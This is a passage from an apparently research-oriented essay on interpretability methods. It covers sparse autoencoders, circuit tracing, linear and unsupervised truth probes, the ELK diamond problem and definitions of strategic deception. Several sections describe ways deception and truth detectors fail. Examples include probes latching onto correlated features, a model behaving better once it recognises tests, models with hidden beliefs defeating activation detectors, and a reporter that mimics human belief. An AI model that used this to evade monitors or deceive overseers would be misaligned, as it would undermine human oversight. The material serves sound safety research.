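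This step depends on human vocabulary. An item that responds to question marks is easy to label, but one that tracks a distinction with no English name will probably get a vague label, or a familiar one that fits only its most obvious examples. Either label would lower the item's score.

A low score is still only weak evidence of an alien concept. Smith and colleagues found that items firing on a large share of all tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads) often made no sense to people. When they changed the penalty to discourage frequent firing, these items largely disappeared and the reconstruction became only slightly worse. The items were probably by-products of the original penalty, which limits how many items fire on average but allows a few to fire almost all the time.

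High average scores can mislead too. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which nearly every item stands for one specific pair of words, while the few remaining items reconstruct the activations. Almost every item would have an excellent label, but the labels would explain almost nothing about the model. Smith and colleagues therefore weight each item's score by how often the item fires.

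### Tracing circuits in a commercial model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a relative of the sparse autoencoder to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a dictionary of 30 million features to stand in for most of the model's machinery. They then drew attribution graphs, each of which shows which features influenced which others as the model produced its next word for a single prompt.

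The model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers checked it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

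Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The stand-in never matches the model exactly, so the graphs include "error nodes" that make up the difference on each prompt, which nobody can interpret. The method also copies the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, without explaining them. The labels are also rough. One of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas, a detail that hardly matters for this prompt but could matter a great deal for another.

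### Would a finished map help?

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that closing all these gaps would produce understanding, partly because no level of detail is obviously the right one. A map could list a network's layers, circuits or single units, but it could also list the program's source code, the compiled machine code, the silicon the code runs on, or the atoms in the silicon. Everyone would agree that listing atoms is absurd, so everyone already accepts that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. But an explanation can also leave out too much. It is useful to know that AlphaZero will give up material for a positional advantage, but that description has too little detail to let anyone control or trust the system.

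This shows that someone has to choose a level, but some choices can still be better than others. Researchers who look for features have a reason to choose that level, because intervening on a feature, such as the one for Texas, changes the model's behaviour in a way they can predict.

Hewitt and colleagues also point to the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Neuroscientists have mapped its whole nervous system, but they argue that this has not been enough to understand the worm meaningfully. The worm has only about 300 neurons, so the size of the map can hardly be the whole problem. However, a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and omits much of what determines how signals pass between them. Researchers who study an artificial network know the exact strength of every connection, can record every activation, and can rerun the network as often as they like with any part changed. The worm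 is therefore good evidence that a map of connections alone is not enough, but much weaker evidence that a map would fall short if it also gave each part's function, as features and circuits are meant to do.

Hewitt and colleagues also draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who was interested in what learners can do with help but not yet alone. They think a successful new word must name something in that zone. Methods that break a network into parts take no account of what people could learn, so the parts may lie outside it. They make this point tentatively and give no example of such a part. The AlphaZero study suggests a partial remedy. Schut and colleagues also found their candidate concepts by optimisation, but then discarded those that a student network could not learn.

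These arguments mix two reasons why a complete account might not produce understanding. The account might be too long. Each part could be described accurately in ordinary words, but nobody could hold millions of parts in mind. Or the descriptions might need concepts that people lack, so that even a single part, studied alone, would make no sense. The argument about levels of detail is mostly about length, and the argument from Vygotsky is about missing concepts.

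The remedies differ as well. People who lack the concepts have to learn them, and a shared vocabulary is an obvious way to do that. If the account is too long, people need summaries and good search tools, and the summaries might use existing words.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

When Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda no longer expected researchers to reverse-engineer models completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, explained why his team had dropped that goal.

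Some of the evidence came from work that Smith and colleagues reported in March. They chose to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, because they wanted a practical task on which sparse autoencoders ought to do well. An ordinary probe trained on labels uses all the activations at once, so it can learn accidental regularities in its training examples. Smith and colleagues expected a detector built from a few clearly defined items in the autoencoder's dictionary to avoid this and to work better on unfamiliar examples.

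The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and held out 1,014 similar ones. Another 3,850 came from different sources and included tricks absent from the training set. Some harmful requests used new jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained alarming text but only asked the model to repeat it in capitals or list synonyms for its key words. The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

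The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the familiar examples and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Detectors that used one dictionary item could not fit the training examples. Combinations of about 20 items did well on familiar examples but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, though the team had predicted the opposite. Training the dictionaries further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

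The team also trained ordinary probes on the rebuilt activations *x̂* instead of the originals. This lowered performance by about 0.002 on familiar test examples and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. With the further-trained dictionaries, the drop on unfamiliar examples was 0.039. The autoencoders had therefore discarded information that the probes needed.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the team had used them to clean the data. One of the items that best separated harmful from harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks, since only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing this helped the ordinary probe as well. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods could reveal such flaws about as well. It also reports that autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding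 them to a pool of simpler detectors brought no consistent gain. Google DeepMind mentions a partial exception, a study in which autoencoders made better detectors of personal information, although they did worse when the text was all in English.

The dictionary did not isolate harmful intent, a human concept, even though the ordinary probe's score shows that the activations contained information about it. One explanation Smith and colleagues consider is a mismatch of concepts, in which the model does not treat harmful intent as a basic concept and the probe picks up a mixture of many others. Another is that the autoencoder learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. They guess that several of these causes are at work together.

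The team's December reasons also mostly concern error and incompleteness. The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders shows no sign of going away, and larger dictionaries keep finding concepts hidden in the error of smaller ones. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so it is hard to tell what the disabled part was doing. Current models also work over several turns of conversation and use other software, which adds steps to any explanation. Models designed to be interpretable might avoid some of these problems, but the team sees no sign that they will become cheap enough to replace the most capable models.

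In a footnote, the team describes networks as having some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of what they do. The team thinks networks also rely on a great many "messy and arcane heuristics" that contribute to performance. A rule of thumb for one odd combination of words might be easy to understand once somebody has pointed it out, but cataloguing a million such rules would be hopeless. So although "arcane" could mean alien, the footnote fits an account that is too long for people to take in at least as well as one that uses concepts they lack.

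The team also argues that partial understanding can be enough. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic derived a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and when it subtracted that direction from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8%. Google DeepMind concedes that the direction might also have contained something that caused the misbehaviour, but doubts it. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple method. Again, people could name the relevant property, being tested, in advance.

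### The case for carrying on

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of complete reverse engineering the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to looking for a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message reveals a little, but the overall picture can mislead. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know she was making. Gao expects this to matter most when behaviour alone cannot settle what is going on, for example when a model may be scheming. He also thinks people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting whether it will work on very different future systems. A commenter on the essay added that training a model against the signal from a partial method gives it an incentive to hide, and that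 a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

In 2022, a well-known circuit for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left much of the network unexplained. Gao now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, achieved this by training models while setting all but the largest weights (the strengths of the network's connections) to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple Python programming tasks, they then deleted every part that the model could do without. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

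Gao and colleagues could draw in full the circuit that determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another registers its type, and an attention head carries the type forward to where the quotation must close. Across the circuits they studied, performance survived when the researchers disabled the rest of the model and collapsed when they disabled the circuit itself.

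Another circuit bears more directly on vocabulary. It helps the model put the right number of closing brackets on Python lists that contain other lists. Gao and colleagues labelled one of the model's internal quantities "nesting depth", a concept familiar to programmers. But the circuit computes this quantity by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so it shrinks as a list gets longer. The researchers correctly predicted from this that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and ordinary models of similar ability made them too.

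The model's "depth" therefore differed systematically from the human concept, much as Hewitt and colleagues would expect. Yet reverse engineering revealed the difference, and we can describe it without a new term by saying that the model tracks the average density of open brackets.

It is unclear how far this success extends. For manual interpretation, the researchers chose circuits that looked simple, and they spent about a day on each. People also devised the tasks, which makes familiar concepts more likely to appear. Gao and colleagues call their sparse models extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They have not scaled the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, though early results suggest that a sparse model could help explain an ordinary one trained separately. Gao hopes that if researchers had a fully interpretable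 version of GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, they would learn how to interpret its successors. He admits that full understanding may be impossible, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available measures of it.

Another commenter objected that no human could hold all the detail a model absorbs from the world. Looking up only the detail relevant to a particular question, as Gao might suggest in reply, would not be enough to make people certain of the answer. They would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which would mean checking all the other detail too. This objection is only about length, so it would hold even if every part had a perfect English label.

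### Describing one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid the problem of length by asking whether a single part has a short description that works. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for individual weights in two sparse and two ordinary models. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model what those places had in common. The language model produced a short program that picks out where the weight should matter, along with a one-line summary in English.

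To test a description, they removed the weight and then restored it only where the description applied. Let *E₀* be the model's prediction error with the weight in place, *E₁* the error without it, and *E_d* the error with the weight restored only in the described places. The description's recovery is

*(E₁ − E_d) / (E₁ − E₀)*,

which is 1 if the described places account for the weight's whole effect and 0 if they account for none of it. They also restored the weight everywhere except the described places, where a good description should recover very little. A description passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect in the described places and at most 25% outside them, and if it applied to no more than half of the text. The strictest results count only weights whose descriptions held up reliably across ten fresh samples of text.

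| Model | Passed on one fresh sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on varied text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that training had set to zero. Even in the most readable model, about 85% of the remaining weights had no short description that held up. Taken at face value, this is evidence that length is not the only obstacle.

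Some of the failures could involve alien concepts, but there are more ordinary explanations. Many weights have too little effect to measure above the noise, and about a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed. A single weight may also be the wrong unit to interpret, as a single letter is for the meaning of a sentence. The labelling model received only eight tokens on either side of each affected place, and a short program can capture a pattern of words more easily than an idea. Some failures could therefore be familiar ideas that need a longer description, or weights that stand for nothing in particular.

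Better dictionaries might help to separate these cases, but there is reason to distrust the present ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of those features. A dictionary item that people cannot describe may therefore mix parts of several concepts they already have.

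To show that missing concepts are the obstacle, researchers would need to find a part of a network with a large, repeatable effect that better tools do not break into familiar pieces. They would also have to show that neither long descriptions nor worked examples convey what it does. None of these studies reports such a part, but none was designed to look for one, and the error nodes in attribution graphs could contain almost anything. Hewitt and colleagues' point about abstraction does not depend on finding such a part. If most of a network's parts are intelligible but too specific to be worth a word, people will still need a more abstract account, which may or may not require new words.

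## What a probe trained on human labels can find

A researcher who wants to know one thing about a network may be able to learn it without explaining the rest, by labeling examples and training a probe on them. The third premise of the argument for a shared vocabulary is that such probes find only what humans can already label. This is almost true by definition for the property she is looking for. But the probe may instead respond to something else that correlates with her labels, and that could be a concept no human has.

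### Training a probe

Let *h* be the list of activations that a model computes for one input, usually taken at a single layer and at the last word. A linear probe gives this input the score

*p = σ(w · h + b)*, where *σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)*.

The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so researchers can treat *p* as a probability. They find the weights *w* and the constant *b* by logistic regression. If *yᵢ* is 1 when example *i* has the property and 0 when it does not, they minimise

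*−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²*.

The sum is large when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set. The researchers then pick a threshold and flag every input that scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms.

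The researchers' knowledge of the property affects the probe only through the labels *yᵢ*. The labels determine which training examples the probe has to separate, but several of the model's internal properties may separate them equally well, and the labels don't determine which one the probe uses.

### Two features that fit the same labels

Suppose a team wants to detect deception. It collects deceptive replies by setting up short stories that get a model to mislead people, and honest replies by asking the model ordinary questions. The model has two relevant features. D is 1 when the model intends to mislead and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 when it writes in a fictional register and 0 otherwise. Because of how the team collected its data, D and F are both 1 in every deceptive training reply and both 0 in every honest one.

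If the network stores the two features along separate directions of equal size, the probe's score is *σ(uD + vF + b)*, where *u* and *v* are the weights on the features. D and F never differ in training, so only the sum of *u* and *v* affects the fit. Weights of 8 and 0 fit as well as weights of 0 and 8, although the second pair gives deception no weight. Regularisation favours equal weights, say 4 and 4, because they give the smallest *u² + v²* for a given sum. With as many deceptive examples as honest ones, *b* is then −4.

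The team runs this probe on 1,000 new replies:

| Type of reply | D | F | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, not fiction | 0 | 0 | 945 | 0.02 |
| Honest fiction | 0 | 1 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Plain lie | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags 55 replies, of which five (9%) are lies. At any higher threshold, it misses every lie. Its AUROC on these replies is still about 0.975, counting ties as half, because each lie scores higher than nearly every honest reply. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC even when most of the replies it flags are honest, especially if lies are rare.

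The team can repair the probe by adding honest stories labelled "honest" and plain lies labelled "deceptive". If all four combinations of D and F are equally common in training, F no longer helps predict the label, and its weight falls to zero.

### When the unwanted feature has no name

The team could guess which examples were missing because fiction is a familiar concept. Guessing might be harder if F were a distinction nobody has a word for.

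The team could still separate F from D. They could read the 55 flagged replies, label the 50 honest ones as honest and retrain the probe, without needing to know what those 50 had in common. They could also collect as many kinds of honest and deceptive replies as possible, hoping that F would vary independently of D among some of them.

Both remedies work only if people can obtain examples in which F or D is present without the other, and can tell which of those examples are deceptive. False alarms make such examples easier to obtain because the probe flags them for review, but it doesn't flag the lies it misses. If the probe had put all its weight on F, it would have flagged the 50 stories and passed all five lies. To find the lies, a reviewer would have had to check the unflagged replies, about one in 190 of which was a lie. If F accompanied every deception that people could stage, but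 was absent from some that the model carried out on its own, relabelling false alarms would never reveal the problem.

A post titled *is this lie detector really just a lie detector* describes something close to the invented case. Its author trained a linear detector on the activations of Mistral-7B, a small open model, as it produced facts and lies. The detector separated the two well, but it also fired when the model wrote stories on request and, more surprisingly, when it wrote correct code or did simple sums. It responded differently to a question about spending 3 of 10 dollars than to the same question about 10 "qubiots", an invented word. The author concluded that the detector might fire whenever the model did something other than recall facts.

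No one had meant to build a detector for that. The author noticed it only by running the detector on varied requests, and could then describe it roughly in ordinary English. Retraining with pairs in which fiction counted as honest and a lie as dishonest stopped the false alarms on fiction but not on reasoning and code, so each kind of false alarm might need its own examples.

### Control tasks

Alternatively, the probe may have learned to do the task itself, using activations that contain only the information needed to work out the label. With enough training data, a sufficiently flexible probe can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

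In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to test how much a probe's accuracy depends on memorisation. They trained probes to recover each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then created a control task with the same 45 possible answers, but assigned each distinct word one answer at random and used it wherever the word appeared. The random answers have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which answer goes with each word. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

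| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes look equally good on the real task, but the more flexible one can memorise nearly any assignment of answers to words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

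Researchers still use control tasks, with some reservations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.5% on the control task. By that measure, it was the least selective of the methods compared, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions an assumption behind control tasks, that activations cannot themselves contain the information needed for random answers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats high selectivity as a sign that a model encodes the property being probed. That goes too far if the property coincides with another. A deception probe that relied entirely on F would separate the team's real labels perfectly and do no better than chance on new replies with random labels, so it would be highly selective even though it detected fiction. Control tasks help to establish that something in the network matches the labels,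 but they don't identify what it is.

Researchers can adapt a control task to test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states, copied from a model's written-out reasoning, would help it answer correctly without that reasoning. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. This rules out position as the whole explanation, but a control like this can only rule out explanations that researchers think to test.

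### Probes for truth

Researchers have most often probed for truth, because people can confidently label many statements as true or false, and because a model that represents the truth while stating something else would be an obvious concern.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's truth probe on LLaMA 30b, an early open model from Meta. They trained it on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested it on scientific facts, which were not in the training data. It was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than chance.

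Training on more examples helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann added the scientific facts themselves and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, and accuracy on negated scientific facts rose to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training sets but not in even slightly different settings.

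In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) showed that a probe can find a feature that matches truth for only some kinds of statement, and that probes on later layers can find a better one. They trained a separate linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds.

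A probe needs as much information to score an AUROC of 0 as to score 1, so the early probes were reliably detecting something, perhaps whether the city and the country belong together. They belong together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", though only the first sentence is true. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along a direction that reverses under negation, and how much lay along one that does not. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for the direction that reverses and 0.1 for the one that does not. The shares were equal by layer 12, and in the middle layers the direction that does not reverse had the larger share.

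This may not fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed late layers. They also used an older model and a probe that itself had four layers, which gave it more room to memorise. In either case, the researchers could use sentences anyone can write to separate truth from the feature that had misled them.

Newer results are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models are more likely to have one. When a model has one, a simple probe trained on labelled statements can find it. Poulis and colleagues report that truth directions work well mainly for facts the model can recall, and less well when it has to count or do several steps of arithmetic to judge a statement. Asking the model to assess whether a statement is correct also changes the direction a probe finds, and can make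 it generalise better.

More varied training data also seems to help. Poulis and colleagues cite an earlier study in which probes trained on one task failed on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalised better. One would expect this if each dataset had different features that happened to correlate with truth, and combining the datasets cancelled out those correlations. A probe for a human concept can also keep working on unfamiliar examples, as the Google DeepMind team's probe for harmful intent did.

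The categories used as labels may be poorly chosen. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to several assumptions behind truth probes and propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes. A truth probe can also miss deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, showed that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. A probe that works on lies a model was instructed to tell may fail on a model with hidden beliefs. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that detectors based on activations became much less accurate on models trained to have such beliefs.

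### Reading too much into a name

Researchers who call something a truth direction may then assume that it has all the properties of truth. Hewitt and colleagues call this the problem of confirmation bias. Researchers hope to find exciting, human-like concepts in networks, so they accept a familiar label too quickly and then judge the finding by what the label means to them.

The sentiment neuron is Hewitt and colleagues' main example. It matched the ratings in one standard collection of sentences fairly well, but that doesn't show how it responds to, for example, sarcasm or a cheerful account of a disaster. People know how they would judge those texts, and the neuron's name makes it easy to assume that its output would agree with them. Hewitt and colleagues give no example of a text for which the neuron's output would differ from a person's judgement.

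Giving the unit a new name, as they propose, would be a useful reminder to check. But nobody would have learned from the name that the early truth probes fail on negations. Levinstein and Herrmann found this in their probes by testing them on negated sentences, and they could report it in existing words. A new name seems most useful for recording that such tests still need doing.

Hewitt and colleagues also ask why, if researchers had already found good concepts of safety inside models, the teams that train leading models for safety don't use them in addition to better training data. This suggests that researchers haven't found such concepts, but the evidence is weak because a probe might be accurate enough to monitor a model without being a practical way to train one.

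### Looking for truth without labels

People cannot label what they do not know, so if an advanced model learned things its overseers could not check, a probe trained only on the overseers' confident judgements might not extend to those things. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to replace labels with the logical rule that if a statement is true, its negation is false. They hoped that few other features in a language model would behave that way.

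Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a set of yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No". It records the activations for both versions. Since the versions obviously differ in their last word, it subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then trains a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, *p⁺* for "Yes" and *p⁻* for "No", by minimising the average of

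*[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min{p⁺, p⁻}²*.

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term favors outputs where one of the probabilities is near 0. Nothing in this procedure specifies which answers are correct.

Averaged over five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment for bias towards one option. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead one model by starting its prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looked like a small step towards finding out what a model knows when its output is wrong. CCS does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used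 labels to pick the end that gave better accuracy, though they describe how one might choose without labels.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can pass the logical test perfectly without tracking truth. Take any feature *g* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question mentions a cat, and define a probe by *p⁺ = g* and *p⁻ = 1 − g*. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the objective's first term is zero. One of them is 0, so the second term is also zero. The objective therefore does not favor a probe for truth over one for cats. The proof does not show that training would find the cat probe, or that a linear probe could express it.

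Farquhar and colleagues showed that a probe trained without labels can detect the wrong feature. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. CCS and two simpler methods without labels had done well on the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to chance when the words were added. The simpler methods mostly detected which word was present instead. CCS detected the word perfectly in many runs but not in others, even though the runs differed only in the probe's random starting values.

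In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced an expert called Alice and stated her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion. In a different experiment, the prompt only implied her views, but almost half the CCS probes still learned them. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods that don't use labels to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from its representation of a character's beliefs.

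*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the failure in terms of prominence. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, which is the last word. CCS then finds the next most prominent difference, which may or may not be truth. In the banana experiment, the activations also grouped by the reviews' sentiment, but less distinctly, and nothing in CCS favored that grouping.

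Methods without labels can avoid the limits of human labelling, but only if their users give up control over what the methods find. In principle, such a method could find a concept that humans don't have, and its users might mistake that concept for truth. Labels at least tie a probe to cases that people care about, even when several features fit the labels.

### The guarded diamond

A well-known problem in AI safety also centres on the choice between what a model knows and what someone would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People say which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out actions that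 lead to them.

Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look fine. But if the predictor produces that video by predicting that the thief will tamper with the camera, then in some sense it contains the information that the diamond is gone, and the problem is to extract that information.

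An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The *direct translator* works out from the predictor's internal state whether the diamond is there, and answers accordingly.
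- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

Training on correct human labels does not favour the honest reporter, the direct translator, because the human simulator gives the same answers. When people make a mistake, only the human simulator copies it, so training on their labels rewards the human simulator.

This is the D and F example again, with D as "the diamond is there" and F as "a person would believe that the diamond is there". F is clearly described in English, but that does not help anyone collect the examples needed to separate it from D. These would have to be cases where people are fooled but the labels are right.

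Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to obtain such cases. In one, a person operates the vault and tries to trick another person, and the operator supplies the labels. That would defeat a reporter that imitates a careless observer, but not one that imitates a thorough observer who checks for every trick a human might think of. The AI could still exploit something no human knows, such as an obscure fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory.

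People could also use AI assistants to learn more about the world before they label anything. The vocabulary camp likewise advises expanding what humans know, and here the purpose is to let people label harder cases. The objection is that training might give the predictor some kinds of knowledge with far less effort than it would take to explain them to people. In a more speculative version, people would adopt whichever picture of the world gives the best predictions, but that picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

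Christiano and colleagues then look for ways to favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data. Penalising complexity might work, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor's model of the world is very large and unfamiliar, translating from it could be even more complex. They are more hopeful about penalising computation, since the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, and they could not rule out that this would work with a clever choice of training data. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another idea, which compares two situations with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which someone has hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, so one could reward reporters whose answers differ.

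These objections come from a deliberately pessimistic method that rejects a proposal if there is one conceivable way it could fail, so they do not show that a reporter trained on human answers would usually become a human simulator. The experiments with Alice's opinion show that a probe can end up detecting what somebody believes, but those probes were trained without labels.

Solving the problem also requires much less than a general translation. Christiano and colleagues write that if the reporter truthfully answered that the video was misleading, people could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked or anything else about the AI's mental state. The question is only about a diamond, even though the plan might depend entirely on alien concepts.

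The reporter still has to translate between the predictor's representation of the world and the human concept of a diamond in a room. In the simplest case, the predictor records what is at every point in space, and the reporter searches those points for the diamond. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the problem, calls learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. To answer a single question, however, the reporter has to map only the few concepts that the question uses. People already have words for those concepts, but they may have no way to check the reporter's answer when the camera has fooled them.

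## Whether deception can be defined and labelled without a general translation

The guard in the diamond example asks one question about a familiar object. Defenders of targeted detection hope that "Is the model deceiving me?" can work as well on almost any subject. Premise (a) requires a definition of deception in human terms that works whatever the model is reasoning about. Premise (c), the claim that researchers can validate detectors, requires examples that they can confidently label.

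### What counts as strategic deception

Smith and colleagues define deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to accomplish some outcome, a definition taken from Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023).

Apollo Research's definition of deception includes failed attempts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* says that philosophers usually treat "deceive" as a verb of success, so a lie that nobody believes does not count as deception. An overseer, however, would want an alarm even if she had seen through the lie. Apollo Research's definition also requires the attempt to be "systematic", meaning goal-directed, which it treats as a matter of degree. A politician who lies consistently to gain power qualifies, but a pathological liar who tells unconnected lies does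 not. An earlier definition required the deceiver to act "intentionally", but Apollo Research replaced this with the desired outcome, which it thought would be easier to establish in practice.

A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it learned the wrong date is making an error, not trying to mislead anyone. Sycophancy, such as praising a bad essay, may be a habit from training, and it counts as strategic only if evidence shows that it serves a goal. In role-play, a model may write a liar's lines for a reader who knows they are fiction, so it isn't deceiving anyone.

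Instructed lying may or may not be strategic deception. If a company secretly tells a model to lie to customers so that they spend more, the model is strategically deceiving them, even though it is doing what its designers want. If a researcher tells a model to lie and then reads the lie herself, she acquires no false belief. Many experiments take this second form because it makes labelling easy: researchers count every reply given under the instruction as a lie. But *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish honest instructions from lying ones even on inserted replies that did not state an answer. A probe may therefore score highly on instructed lying by detecting the instruction.

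Smith and colleagues prefer the narrow definition for a practical reason. Developers can measure flattery in a model's behaviour and train it away, but a strategically deceptive model might detect what they were measuring and behave well until the measurement stopped.

### Deception as a mismatch

The best argument for targeted detection is that the definition does not refer to any particular subject. For any claim *p*, let *r(p)* be how likely the system internally represents *p* to be, and *s(p)* how likely a listener thinks *p* is after hearing from the system. A deceiver deliberately makes *s(p)* differ from *r(p)*. A detector might register this difference without interpreting *p*, much as an auditor can see that two sets of accounts don't match without understanding the business.

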